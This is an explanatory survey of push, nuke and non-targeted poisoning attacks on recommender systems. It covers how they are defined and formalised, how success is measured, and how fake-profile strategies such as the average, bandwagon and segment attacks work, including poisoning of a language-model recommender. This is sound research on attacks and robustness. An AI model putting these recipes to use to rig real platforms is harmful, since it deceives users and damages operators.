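# Promote and Nuke Attacks on Recommender Systems: Targeted Goals and Non-Targeted Degradation

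## How recommender systems learn from users, and three ways to corrupt them

A recommender system is software that searches a catalogue too large for anyone to look through and picks the items a particular person is likely to want. Shops use recommenders for products, streaming services for films and songs, and news sites for stories. Most recommenders learn from their users, so anyone who can become a user can supply some of the data the system learns from.

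People who deliberately give a recommender system false data usually have one of three goals. A push attack, or promotion attack, is meant to make the system recommend a chosen item more often. A nuke attack, or demotion attack, is meant to make it recommend a chosen item less often. A non-targeted attack is meant to make recommendations worse overall. All three are forms of poisoning, which means adding false data to a system's training data to change what it learns.

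### Collaborative filtering

Most research on these attacks concerns collaborative filtering, a method that recommends items to a person based on the ratings or behaviour of similar people, or on similar items. The ratings form a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Nearly all the cells are empty because each user rates only a small fraction of the catalogue, so the system estimates the missing ratings.

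Burke, Mobasher and colleagues (2005), in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, worked through a small example with books and ratings from 0 to 1. Alice has rated four books, and the system must guess how she would rate another, Item6. These are some of the rows in their table, with the users least like Alice first:

| | Item1 | Item2 | Item3 | Item4 | Item5 | Item6 | Similarity to Alice |
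|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | | ? | |
| User2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| User4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.87 |
| User3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | | 0.0 | 0.97 |
| Attack4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Attack1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | | 1.0 | 1.00 |

User-based collaborative filtering compares rows. For every other user, it calculates the correlation between that person's ratings and Alice's on the books both have rated. The last column shows this correlation, where 1 means the ratings rise and fall together exactly. The system then averages the Item6 ratings of the few users closest to Alice, called her "neighbours". The closest genuine users are User3, User4 and User2. They disliked the book, rating it about 0.13 on average, so Alice will not see it.

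The two attack rows belong to Eve, who wrote Item6. Attack1 copies Alice's ratings and Attack4 copies User3's, and both add a perfect score for Eve's book. Attack1 is now Alice's nearest neighbour, so the system predicts a rating of 1.0. With three neighbours instead of one, the average of Attack1, Attack4 and User3 is about 0.67, and the system still recommends the book. The attack was easy for Eve because she knew everybody's ratings. Burke and colleagues doubted that a real attacker could copy the data so exactly.

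Item-based collaborative filtering compares columns. To predict Alice's rating of Item6, it finds books whose ratings across all users resemble Item6's and checks how Alice rated them. Eve's copied rows have little effect here. An attacker can write a whole row but can only add entries to a column that real users have already partly filled, so the two methods call for different fake profiles.

Matrix factorisation predicts ratings without using neighbours, on the assumption that a small number *k* of hidden factors accounts for most of the ratings in the table. The system describes each user *i* and each item *j* by lists of *k* numbers, $u_i$ and $v_j$. It predicts the user's rating of the item by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, written $u_i \cdot v_j$. It chooses the numbers whose predictions come closest to the ratings it already has, with a small penalty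 on large values, and then uses them to fill the empty cells. Because the system fits $v_j$ to genuine and false ratings together, false ratings of an item change $v_j$ and therefore the item's predicted rating for every real user. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) shows how to compute near-optimal attacks on such systems.

The newest type, generative recommenders, already runs on large short-video platforms. Each item has a short code, a user's history becomes a string of codes, and a language model generates the code of the item to show next. The model still learns from user histories. In *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) added false histories amounting to less than 1% of the training data, which made the model recommend a chosen item far more often to people who had just looked at a particular popular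 item.

### What the system predicts, and from what

Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, distinguished two kinds of recommender output. In prediction mode, a recommender estimates how much a user will like a given item. In recommendation mode, it shows the user a top-N list, the N items ranked highest by predicted interest. An attack can change an item's predicted score without getting it onto that list. If false ratings move a film from 900th place to 500th, the attacker gains nothing from users who look only at the first ten. Lam and Riedl argued that researchers should judge an attack by its effect on whichever output people see, which in online shops is mostly the list.

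The input can also be explicit or implicit. Explicit feedback is what people give on purpose, such as ratings and reviews. Implicit feedback is what the system records of their behavior, such as clicks, views and purchases. Burke and colleagues noted that implicit data affects attackers in two ways. First, an attacker cannot simply assign scores to a list of items, and would need software that moves through the site like a visitor. Second, implicit data contains no negative ratings. If page A got less attention than page B, the system may conclude that people preferred B, but it has no grounds to conclude that they disliked A. This makes a nuke attack harder, because the attacker cannot use clicks to give an item a low rating.

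### How false data gets in

In most information systems, a stranger can change the system's behavior only by breaking in. Burke and colleagues pointed out that recommenders are supposed to change in response to strangers, so the operator has to work out which strangers are lying. A companion paper by Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, traced most of the known weaknesses to this openness and to the systems' reliance on users' own judgments. Collaborative filtering has no built-in way to tell honest ratings from dishonest ones. Operators can make accounts harder to create, for instance with CAPTCHAs, but every hurdle also puts off some honest people whose ratings the system needs.

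An unusual opinion does not prove dishonesty. In 2008, video-game fans complained in large numbers on the Amazon page of the game *Spore* about its copy protection. They skewed its ratings, but as far as anyone can tell they were real people with a real grievance. Researchers define an attack as one party running many accounts and passing them off as separate people, so they don't count protests of this kind.

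Each of those accounts is a fake profile, meaning an account that the attacker creates or controls, along with its ratings or behaviour. *Towards Robust Recommendation*, a review of the field by Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), describes an attack on a chosen item by its attack size, target item and filler items. The attack size is the number of fake users, and the target item is the one the attacker wants raised or lowered. Filler items are everything else the fake users rate so that their profiles resemble real ones. Some attackers also pick a few items by hand and give them particular scores to strengthen the effect.

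In Eve's profiles, the ratings of Items 1 to 4 are filler that made Attack1 a neighbour of Alice. Only the score for Item6 served Eve's purpose. To demote a rival's book instead, she could have kept the filler and changed that score from 1.0 to 0.0, so in principle one edit turns a push attack into a nuke attack. A non-targeted attack has no target item, and any of its ratings may cause the damage.

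### Where the three goals come from

The study of these attacks began with O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre's *Promoting Recommendations* (2002). Researchers at the time were comparing collaborative filtering algorithms by accuracy, and O'Mahony and his colleagues objected that this left out robustness, the ability to make good predictions from noisy data. Their main innovation was to consider that the noise might be deliberate, and they described and tested several strategies a malicious user might follow. Their 2004 paper, *An Evaluation of Neighbourhood Formation on the Performance of Collaborative Filtering*, described robustness in terms of consistency, meaning that a robust system keeps making the same predictions despite the noise.

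Burke and colleagues took the terms "push" and "nuke" from this group's work. They also credited the group with two measures, one for an attack's effect on the whole system and one, which the group named stability, for the shift in the attacked item's ratings. The group was therefore already measuring harm to a system separately from changes to an item's ratings before anyone had listed the two as separate goals of attackers.

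In 2004, Lam and Riedl, who ran the film recommender MovieLens at the University of Minnesota, listed three intents behind attacks on recommender systems. They called the first two, pushing items and nuking them, "straightforward". The third was to reduce the quality of predictions and recommendations across the whole system, so that users stop trusting it and eventually stop using it. Lam and Riedl thought a competing recommender might benefit from this, but their experiments covered only push and nuke attacks.

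Li and colleagues formalized the third goal mathematically in 2016 and introduced new names borrowed from computer security. An "availability attack" aims to make the predictions so wrong that the system becomes useless. An "integrity attack" aims to raise or lower the popularity of chosen items, and the attacker sets the direction by giving each item a positive or negative weight. They also defined a "hybrid attack" that combines the two, including a version in which the attacker promotes an item while disturbing the other recommendations as little as possible to avoid notice. Burke and colleagues had already described a different mixture, the "segmented attack", in which a seller promotes one book while nuking its rivals among readers who like that genre.

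### One goal, several names

Later papers kept the three goals but renamed them. Two surveys from overlapping teams, *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) and *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), use the terms "system degradation" and "targeted manipulation". *Spattack* (2025), which covers recommenders trained across users' devices without pooling their data, uses only "targeted" and "untargeted". A nuke attack is occasionally called a "pull attack".

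| | Push attack | Nuke attack | Non-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lam and Riedl | push | nuke | damaging the system as a whole |
| Li and colleagues | integrity attack | integrity attack | availability attack |
| Wang, Gao and colleagues; Wang, Yu and colleagues | targeted manipulation | targeted manipulation | system degradation, untargeted attack |
| Cheng and colleagues | targeted attack (push) | targeted attack (nuke) | non-targeted attack |
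| *Spattack* | targeted attack | no name | untargeted attack |
| Zhang and colleagues | targeted attack | no name | untargeted attack |

Papers define "targeted" differently. Cheng and colleagues call an attack targeted if it aims to promote or demote a particular item. In *Spattack* and in Zhang and colleagues' paper, a targeted attack promotes an item and an untargeted one degrades the system, so neither category covers demoting an item. The omission may come from treating demotion as simply the reverse of promotion. *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2023) covers demotion in a footnote, where fake users give the item the minimum rating instead of the maximum. The trends are similar, and the paper does not discuss them separately.

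The same paper also uses "targeted" in another sense, to describe the users an attack is meant to reach. Its fake users rate filler items that are popular with one cluster of like-minded users, so that matrix factorisation places them in that cluster, and at least 90% of the fake users ended up in the intended cluster. *Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) likewise names the attack after the users. *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires* (2025) uses both meanings within a few lines, first in "targeted promotion attacks", meaning attacks to promote an item, and then in "targeted user groups".

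Lam and Riedl distinguished between target items and target users from the start. In their example, a recommender suggests a heavy metal album to a classical music lover, who will never buy it and may wonder why it appeared. An attacker can choose both the item and the audience, pushing or nuking the item for everyone or for one group. Wang, Yu and colleagues define targeted manipulation this way. *IndirectAD* (2025) avoids confusing target items with target users by using the phrase "item promotion".

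The confusion matters when a paper makes a general claim. According to *Spattack*, targeted attacks are typically stealthier and more harmful in practice than untargeted ones. Cheng and colleagues write that targeted attacks are easier to carry out than non-targeted ones and more common in the real world, and that researchers mostly use non-targeted attacks to test a model's robustness. The two statements agree less than they seem to, because the *Spattack* claim is only about promotion and gives no reason to think that a nuke attack is stealthy or harmful.

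## The attacker's goal as a formula, and how success is measured

Computing the strongest possible attack requires a number that rises as the attacker gets closer to the goal. Li and colleagues defined one for each kind of attacker, in a form that lets a single search procedure find fake ratings for any of them.

### Three goals in one notation

The system has $m$ genuine users and $n$ items. In the ratings table $M$, the cell $M_{ij}$ holds user $i$'s rating of item $j$. The set $\Omega$ contains the filled cells, and $\Omega^C$ contains the empty ones. The attacker adds $\alpha m$ fake users, so $\alpha = 0.05$ means one fake user for every twenty genuine ones. Each fake user rates at most $B$ items, with ratings between $-\Lambda$ and $\Lambda$.

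Two sets of predictions matter. $\bar{M}_{ij}$ is the rating the system would predict if nobody attacked it. $\hat{M}_{ij}$ is the rating it predicts after learning from the genuine and fake users together. The attacker picks the fake ratings that make a utility, $R$, as large as possible. For an availability attack, which is Li and colleagues' name for a non-targeted attack, the utility is

$$R^{\text{av}} = \sum_{(i,j) \in \Omega^C} \left(\hat{M}_{ij} - \bar{M}_{ij}\right)^2$$

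This formula adds up the squared differences between the predictions with and without the attack, over every empty cell. Because of the squaring, a rise counts as much as a fall, and moving one prediction by two stars counts as much as moving four predictions by one star. Li and colleagues describe the goal as maximising error, but the formula compares the system's predictions with its own earlier ones, not with people's real opinions, so an attack that happened to make the predictions more accurate would also score well.

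For an integrity attack, which covers both pushes and nukes, the utility is

$$R^{\text{in}} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j \in J_0} w(j)\, \hat{M}_{ij}$$

Here $J_0$ is the set of target items and $w(j)$ is the weight that sets the direction of the attack on item $j$. With a positive weight, the total grows as the item's predicted ratings rise, and with a negative weight it grows as they fall. An author like Eve could give her own book a weight of 1 and a rival's book a weight of −1 in the same attack.

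The hybrid attack adds the two utilities together:

$$R^{\text{hybrid}} = \mu_1 R^{\text{av}} + \mu_2 R^{\text{in}}$$

The coefficients $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ set how much the attacker cares about each part. If $\mu_1$ is zero, the attacker doesn't care what happens to the rest of the system. If it is negative, every disturbed prediction counts against the attacker, who wants to move the target item and leave everything else as it was, which Li and colleagues call leaving a "light trace". A non-targeted attacker wants this disturbance to be as large as possible, so a non-targeted attack has a different goal from a push or nuke, even one with many targets.

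*Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (2024) comes close to that view. It describes "random vandalism" as a mixture of pushes and nukes that maximises the system's error. This is accurate in that a vandal's fake users do raise some items and lower others. But the vandal doesn't care which, so the availability formula has no weights.

### Finding the best fake ratings

The fake ratings affect the predictions only through training, so to score a set of fake ratings the attacker has to retrain a copy of the system on them. This makes the attack a two-level optimisation problem, in which the system fits its model to the data on the inner level and the attacker adjusts the data on the outer level. Tang, Wen and Wang (2020) explicitly formulate the attack this way in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, and Wang, Yu and colleagues use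 the same two levels to define poisoning in general.

Li and colleagues' main method is projected gradient ascent (PGA). It starts with fake users who give random ratings to randomly chosen items. It then trains the model, calculates which way each fake rating should move to increase $R$, moves it a little, brings any rating outside the allowed range back into it, and repeats. Their second method is somewhat less effective, but its fake users resemble real ones more closely.

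The hard step is working out whether to raise or lower each rating. Li and colleagues' derivation follows how a fake rating changes the hidden factors of the item it rates, but it treats the genuine users' factors as unaffected, which is an approximation. Tang and colleagues argued that all earlier optimised attacks got this step wrong because they ignored how the trained model depends on the fake data, but this criticism is too harsh on Li and colleagues. Tang and colleagues also found that exact calculation can make an attack much more harmful, so Li and colleagues' 2016 results may understate what a well-informed attacker could do.

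### Four attackers on MovieLens

Li and colleagues tested their attacks on MovieLens data with 20 million ratings of 27,000 films by 138,000 people. They used only people who had rated at least 20 films and shifted the rating scale to run from −2 to 2. They assumed that the attacker knew the algorithm and its settings, because they wanted to measure the worst case. The target was one film, chosen at random from those with an average predicted rating of about 0.8, and its weight was 2. They tried four combinations of the coefficients:

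| $\mu_1$ | $\mu_2$ | What the attacker wants | What they plotted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Disturb all predictions | RMSE |
| 1 | −1 | Disturb all predictions and lower the film's rating | RMSE |
| 0 | 1 | Raise the film's rating | The film's average rating |
| −1 | 1 | Raise the film's rating and disturb little else | The film's average rating |

Here, root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared difference between the predictions with and without the attack. It expresses the availability utility as an average change in predicted ratings, measured in stars.

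An attacker who also wanted to lower the film's rating caused a slightly smaller RMSE than one who only wanted disruption. PGA caused the largest RMSE, followed closely by the stealthier method. Both did better than fake users who rated random films at random, and both were also better at raising the chosen film's rating. The team repeated the tests with another way of filling in the table, using 1,000 users and 1,700 films, and saw similar patterns.

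The experiment does not show how far a nuke alone would have lowered the film's rating. None of the four attackers is a plain nuke, which would need $\mu_1 = 0$ and $\mu_2 = -1$. The only setting that includes a nuke combines it with an attack on the whole system, and for that setting the paper plots RMSE instead of the film's rating.

### Goals for top-N lists

Under the integrity formula, raising a film's predicted rating from 2 to 3 counts as much as raising it from 4 to 5. Lam and Riedl had already objected to this way of counting in 2004, because a film with a predicted rating of 3 rarely makes anyone's recommendation list. In *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, Fang, Gong and Liu (2020) raised the same objection to Li and colleagues' attacks, which were designed to change every missing rating.

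Fang and colleagues instead asked the attacker to maximise the hit ratio, which is the share of genuine users whose top-N list contains the target item $t$. The trouble with the hit ratio as a goal is that it moves in jumps. An item is either on a user's list or off it, so a small change in a fake rating usually makes no difference and gives the attacker no hint about what to try next. Fang and colleagues therefore replaced it with a smooth approximation:

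$$\sum_{i} \sum_{j \in L_i} g\left(\hat{M}_{ij} - \hat{M}_{it}\right), \qquad g(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x/b}}$$

$L_i$ is user $i$'s current top-N list. For each item on the list, $g$ is close to 1 if the item is well ahead of the target, one half if the two are tied, and close to 0 if the target is well ahead. The constant $b$ sets how sharply $g$ changes. The attacker makes this sum small to move the target above the items on users' lists. In a test on Yelp reviews with one fake user for every 200 real ones, the attack using the new goal put the target on about 23% of lists, compared with 16% for PGA.

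Tang and colleagues defined a similar goal for systems that learn from clicks and purchases. They turn each user's scores for all items into shares that add up to 1, and the attacker tries to increase the target item's share. They said similar techniques would work for nuke attacks but did not discuss those attacks.

An attacker can push an item off people's lists by lowering its score or by raising the scores of other items. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses the second method to treat demotion as a special case of promotion. The integrity formula cannot express this method. If a rival's book falls from eighth place to twelfth while its predicted rating stays the same, an attacker with a negative weight on that book scores nothing for the drop.

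*PORE* (2023), a paper on recommenders with provable limits on what fake users can do, defines the attacker's system-wide goal as reducing the overlap between a user's recommendations before and after the attack. Like the availability formula, this measure compares the system's output with its own earlier output. If an attack replaces three of a user's ten recommended films, the overlap is seven, whether the new films are better, worse or the attacker's own.

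### Measuring an attack on one item

Prediction shift is the oldest of the common measures. Lam and Riedl calculated it as the average change in the target items' predicted ratings in the direction the attacker wants, so a successful nuke has a positive shift. Wang, Yu and colleagues define it as the increase in the predicted rating, which gives the same nuke a negative shift. Anyone comparing papers has to check which definition each one uses.

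To measure what people see, Lam and Riedl looked at 137,991 searches for recommendations on MovieLens and found that half of them ended within the first 40 films. They then defined Expected Top-N Occupancy as the average number of target items in a user's top-N list, and set N to 40. They also had to deal with ties, since several items can have the same predicted rating and only some of them will fit on the list. Their example is a top-5 list for which the attacker's targets are items E and F:

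| Item | Predicted rating | Chance of a place on the list | Adds to the occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5.0 | certain | 0 |
| E (target) | 4.9 | certain | 1 |
| D | 4.7 | certain | 0 |
| F (target) | 4.5 | two in three | 0.67 |
| A and C | 4.5 | two in three each | 0 |

B, E and D take the first three places. A, C and F are tied for the last two, so F gets one of them two times out of three if the system breaks ties at random. E therefore counts as 1 and F as two thirds, and the occupancy for this user is about 1.67. Without this rule, an attack that raised dozens of items to the same top score would look far more successful than it was.

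With one target item and no ties, the average occupancy equals the hit ratio, which most later papers use, though they don't all divide by the same number of users. Fang and colleagues divide by all genuine users. Chen and colleagues count only users who have not rated the item, and *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) counts only those who have not interacted with it. The choice hardly matters for an obscure item, but if 40% of users have already rated a popular item and the system recommends it to half of the others, the hit ratio is 30% by the first method and 50% by the second.

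A system may have recommended an item even without an attack, so a high hit ratio afterward doesn't prove that the attack worked. To account for this, the *AlignPoison* experiments run the clean and poisoned models on the same user histories and subtract the clean model's hit ratio from the poisoned model's. If the clean model shows the item to 12% of users and the poisoned model shows it to 20%, the measured effect is 8 percentage points. This difference can shrink as the recommendation list gets longer, because the clean model is more likely to include the item on a long list.

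The hit ratio also counts first place the same as twentieth. *IndirectAD* adds the target's average rank among all candidate items and its reciprocal rank, which is 1 for first place, one half for second and one quarter for fourth. *PACT* (2026), which studies news articles rewritten to get them recommended, reports the average number of places an article gains and the share of cases in which it gains any. An article can gain many places and still rank too low for anyone to see it, so the paper also reports how many target articles reach each user's top 50.

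Some attackers want to promote an item to a particular group of users. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) measures the success of these attacks as the hit ratio in the target group minus the hit ratio among everyone else, so an attack that pushed the item to all users equally would score close to zero.

### Why nukes need different treatment

In their 2004 paper, Lam and Riedl also tried Power of Attack, a measure from early work by O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre. It is the share of predictions for the target items that the attack fails to move all the way to the end of the rating scale, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The measure makes some sense for pushes, because an item with a predicted rating of 5 will probably appear on a user's recommendation list. A nuke doesn't need to move predictions that far. If everything on a user's list has a prediction above 4.5, lowering an item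 from 4.8 to 4.2 removes it as surely as lowering it to 1.

Power of Attack can be misleading. In one nuke attack on a user-based system, 100 fake users gave the target films the lowest rating and gave other films ratings close to their averages. Power of Attack was 0.943, meaning that fewer than 6% of the predictions reached the minimum. By that measure the attack almost completely failed, yet the target films appeared in people's top 40 about 75% less often. On an item-based system, Power of Attack was about the same for two nuke attacks with opposite effects. One cut the target films' appearances by 71%, while the other, whose fake users rated the remaining films at random, more than quadrupled them. Lam and Riedl advised against relying on Power of Attack alone.

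List-based measures have a different problem with nukes, because an item's appearances cannot fall below zero. Before the attacks, the average user's top 40 on the user-based system contained 0.57 of the 22 target films. The strongest push increased that by 1,918%, but no nuke could have reduced it by more than 100%. In Fang and colleagues' Yelp data, the target items were on only 0.15% of lists before the attack, so a nuke would have had almost nothing to remove. A fair test of a nuke needs target items that already appear on users' lists, and percentage changes for pushes and nukes cannot be compared directly.

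### Measuring damage to the whole system

For non-targeted attacks, researchers mostly borrow the measures they already use for accuracy. Designers of recommenders hide some genuine ratings, have the system predict them and see how far off it is. Mean absolute error, or MAE, is the average size of the miss. RMSE squares the misses before averaging and then takes the square root, so large misses count for more:

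$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{(i,j) \in T} \left(\hat{M}_{ij} - M_{ij}\right)^2}$$

$T$ is the set of hidden ratings and $|T|$ is how many there are. If a system predicts two of three hidden ratings perfectly and misses the other by two stars, its MAE is 0.67 and its RMSE is 1.15. This is the usual RMSE, which compares predictions with real ratings. It is above zero even when nobody attacks, so the damage is how much it increases. The RMSE in Li and colleagues' experiment compares predictions with earlier predictions, so it starts at zero.

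When the system produces lists, the common metric is NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain). Each relevant item on the list earns $1/\log_2(p+1)$ points, where $p$ is its position, so an item in first place earns 1 point, third 0.5 and seventh 0.33. NDCG is the total divided by the highest possible total.

Which items NDCG counts as relevant depends on the attacker's goal. When researchers measure recommendation quality, the relevant items are those the person went on to choose, and a non-targeted attacker wants a low NDCG. When *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* and *IndirectAD* measure a push, only the target items are relevant, and the attacker wants a high NDCG. Hit ratio is also used in both ways. *Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation* (2025) uses it for the accuracy of a recommender built on a language model, and measures damage as the share of that accuracy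 lost when an attacker tampers with the model's prompt. A fall from 0.060 to 0.045 would be a loss of 25%.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether a push or nuke attack succeeded. None of Lam and Riedl's attacks raised MAE by more than 0.023 stars, not even the push that multiplied the target films' appearances about twentyfold.

Fujisaki and Yang (2026), in *Hijacking online reviews*, measured all three kinds of harm in one simulation. They gave 50 items a known true quality and had simulated users choose what to review, partly based on the displayed average ratings. A single dishonest reviewer gave the worst item the top rating and the best item the lowest. They then recorded the increase in RMSE, the number of places the best item fell and the number of places the worst item rose. All three were largest when the items had no earlier reviews. With ten honest reviews per item, the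 increase in RMSE was close to zero.

The three measures gave different results when Fujisaki and Yang added contrarian users, who prefer to review items with low averages. These users reduced the increase in RMSE, with most of the benefit coming from the first 10% of them, and they limited the rise of the worst item. They helped the best item much less, and inconsistently. Judged by RMSE alone, the contrarians would seem to have repaired most of the damage. The simulation is very simple, and on a real platform nobody knows an item's true quality, but it shows that overall error can improve while a successful nuke remains in place.

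### What the result is worth to the attacker

Each of these measures tracks one kind of outcome, while a real attacker may want several things at once. Burke and colleagues suggested using expected utility, a standard tool in economics:

$$E(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k P(k)$$

Here $k$ runs over the possible recommendation outcomes, $P(k)$ is the probability of outcome $k$, and $w_k$ is its value to the attacker. The attacker's gain is $\delta = E(u') - E(u)$, the expected utility after the attack minus that before it. If the attacker values only having their item appear on a user's list, the gain is the change in how often it appears, which is roughly what Lam and Riedl measured.

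The approach becomes more useful when the attacker has rivals. Suppose Eve values a list with her book and no rival's book at 3, a list with both at 1, a list with neither at 0 and a list with only a rival's book at −1. The probabilities here are invented:

| Outcome | Worth to Eve | Before | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eve's book only | 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Both books | 1 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
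| Neither book | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Rival's book only | −1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Expected utility | | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

Attack A puts Eve's book on 40% of lists and attack B puts it on 25%, so A has the better hit ratio. But A mostly places her book next to a rival's, so its payoff is 0.40, compared with 0.65 for B. Burke and colleagues noticed a similar problem in their own example, where a simple push did nothing to lower the scores of other books in the same genre and might even have raised them.

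Li and colleagues' integrity formula can also reward raising some items and lowering others, but it adds up each item's ratings separately, so it can't make Eve's book worth more when the rival's is missing. Burke and colleagues' weights can, because they apply to whole outcomes. However, a researcher has to guess what each outcome is worth to an attacker, since attackers have no reason to disclose it.

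The payoff also leaves out the attack's cost. In 2004, Lam and Riedl listed the main costs as the number of fake users and ratings, the difficulty of getting past a site's hurdles, and the effort of learning about the system. They suggested weighing these against an attack's effect to see whether it was worth carrying out. Twenty years later, Wang, Yu and colleagues wrote that the relationship between an attack's cost and its economic impact was still unclear.

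## Pushing an item into recommendations

On a system that uses one neighbour, Eve's copied profiles raised Alice's predicted rating of Eve's book from 0 to 1, but Eve could build them only because she knew everybody's ratings. Burke and colleagues called this a perfect knowledge attack, and most early research on push attacks looked for methods that needed less knowledge of the ratings.

### The classic attacks

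Every fake profile in a push attack gives the target item the highest rating. The attack types differ in how they fill in the rest of the profile, and therefore in what the attacker needs to know beforehand.

| Attack | Ratings for the other items | What the attacker must know | Effect on user-based systems | Effect on item-based systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random scores around the average of all ratings | That one average | Weaker than the average attack | Small |
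| Average | Random scores around each item's own average | The average rating of each filler item | Large | Small |
| Bandwagon | Top scores for a few best-sellers, random scores for some others | Which items are popular | Nearly as large as the average attack | Small |
| Segment | Top scores for items that one group likes, the lowest score for the rest | What that group likes | Large within the group | Large within the group |

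Mobasher and colleagues divided the effort of an attack into learning about the system and entering the ratings. The random attack is easy to plan but laborious to carry out, because each fake user usually has to rate almost the whole catalogue. The average attack requires the average rating of every filler item, but many sites display these averages, and a small number of filler items is enough. The bandwagon attack requires no data from the site, since anyone can find out which books are best-sellers.

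Burke and colleagues tried the bandwagon attack on Alice too. Items 1, 2 and 5 are now the best-sellers, and Eve's fake users rate only those and her own book:

| | Item1 | Item2 | Item3 | Item4 | Item5 | Item6 | Similarity to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | | ? | |
| User3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | | 0.0 | 0.97 |
| Attack1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | | | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
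| Attack3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | | | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Attack4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | | | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

All three of Alice's nearest neighbours are now fake, so a system that averages three neighbours predicts 1.0, compared with 0.67 when Eve copied real profiles. Burke and colleagues therefore called this attack more successful than the one with perfect knowledge. But the example makes the attack look more effective than it would be in practice. Alice has only two books in common with each fake user, and a correlation calculated from two pairs of ratings is always 1 or −1, unless one person gave both books the same score. Attack1 counts as a perfect match even though it rated Item2 at 0.8 and Alice rated it at 0.2. Burke and colleagues acknowledged that real systems ignore neighbours who share too few items, so a real attacker would have to rate more best-sellers.

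*Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*, by Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues, compares the attacks on a MovieLens dataset of 943 people and 1,682 films. The results are averages over 50 films, each attacked separately. Ratings run from 1 to 5 and average 3.6, so a prediction shift of 1.4 would raise an average film to the maximum. With about ten fake profiles, or 1% of the number of real users, the average attack shifted predictions on a user-based system far more than the random attack did. Both attacks affected the item-based system much less.

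### Why item-based systems resisted, and how the segment attack got through

Item-based systems compare books, not readers. Mobasher and colleagues measured the similarity of two books with the adjusted cosine, which subtracts each person's average rating $\bar{r}_u$ because some people rate everything highly:

$$\text{sim}(i,j) = \frac{\sum_u (r_{ui} - \bar{r}_u)(r_{uj} - \bar{r}_u)}{\sqrt{\sum_u (r_{ui} - \bar{r}_u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_u (r_{uj} - \bar{r}_u)^2}}$$

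A fake user raises the similarity of two items only by rating both well above that user's own average, or both well below it. The average attack doesn't do this. Suppose a fake user gives the target film 5 and 19 other films about 3.6 each. The user's average is 3.67, so the target is 1.33 above it and a typical filler film is 0.07 below it. The product of these differences is about −0.09, which hardly affects the sum. Copying real profiles is no better. In the small book example, Burke and colleagues found that Eve's copied profiles made an item-based system slightly less likely to recommend her book to Alice than if Eve had done nothing.

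They then designed an attack for item-based systems, which they called a consistency attack. Eve's fake users all give a rating of 1.0 to her book and to Items 1, 3 and 4, which Alice likes. For Items 2 and 5 they give 1.0 in some profiles and 0.0 in others, so that those books don't follow the same pattern. The similarities change as follows:

| | Item1 | Item2 | Item3 | Item4 | Item5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
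| Alice's rating | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | |
| Similarity to Eve's book before | −0.78 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.38 | −0.70 |
| Similarity to Eve's book after | 0.77 | −0.09 | 0.92 | 0.11 | −0.27 |

The usual formula predicts Alice's rating of an item by averaging her ratings of other items, weighted by their similarity to it and leaving out those with negative similarity. With this formula, her predicted rating of Eve's book rises from 0.54 to 0.77. Nearly all of the rise comes from Item1, Alice's favourite, whose similarity to Eve's book went from very low to very high.

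This attack requires Eve to know Alice's favourites and to start again for the next reader. Mobasher and colleagues instead targeted a group of readers with similar tastes. A children's fantasy author, for example, only needs to know that Harry Potter readers are a good audience, not what any particular child has read. In this segment attack, each fake user gives the top score to the target and a few items the group loves, and the lowest score to everything else. Suppose a fake user gives 5 to the target and three horror films, and 1 to 16 other films. The user's average is 1.8, so the target and the horror films are each 3.2 above it. Multiplying the target's deviation from the average by a horror film's gives about 10, while multiplying it by any other film's gives about −2.6. These ratings therefore make the target more similar to the horror films and less similar to the others.

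Burke and colleagues' original version was also meant to push down the rival books, but they saw that this was hard to do with one set of profiles. Fake users who dislike the rivals no longer resemble the readers Eve wants to reach, most of whom like some of those books. In Mobasher and colleagues' version, the fake users give the rivals top scores, which can put Eve's book in front of the right readers but doesn't help her displace the rivals.

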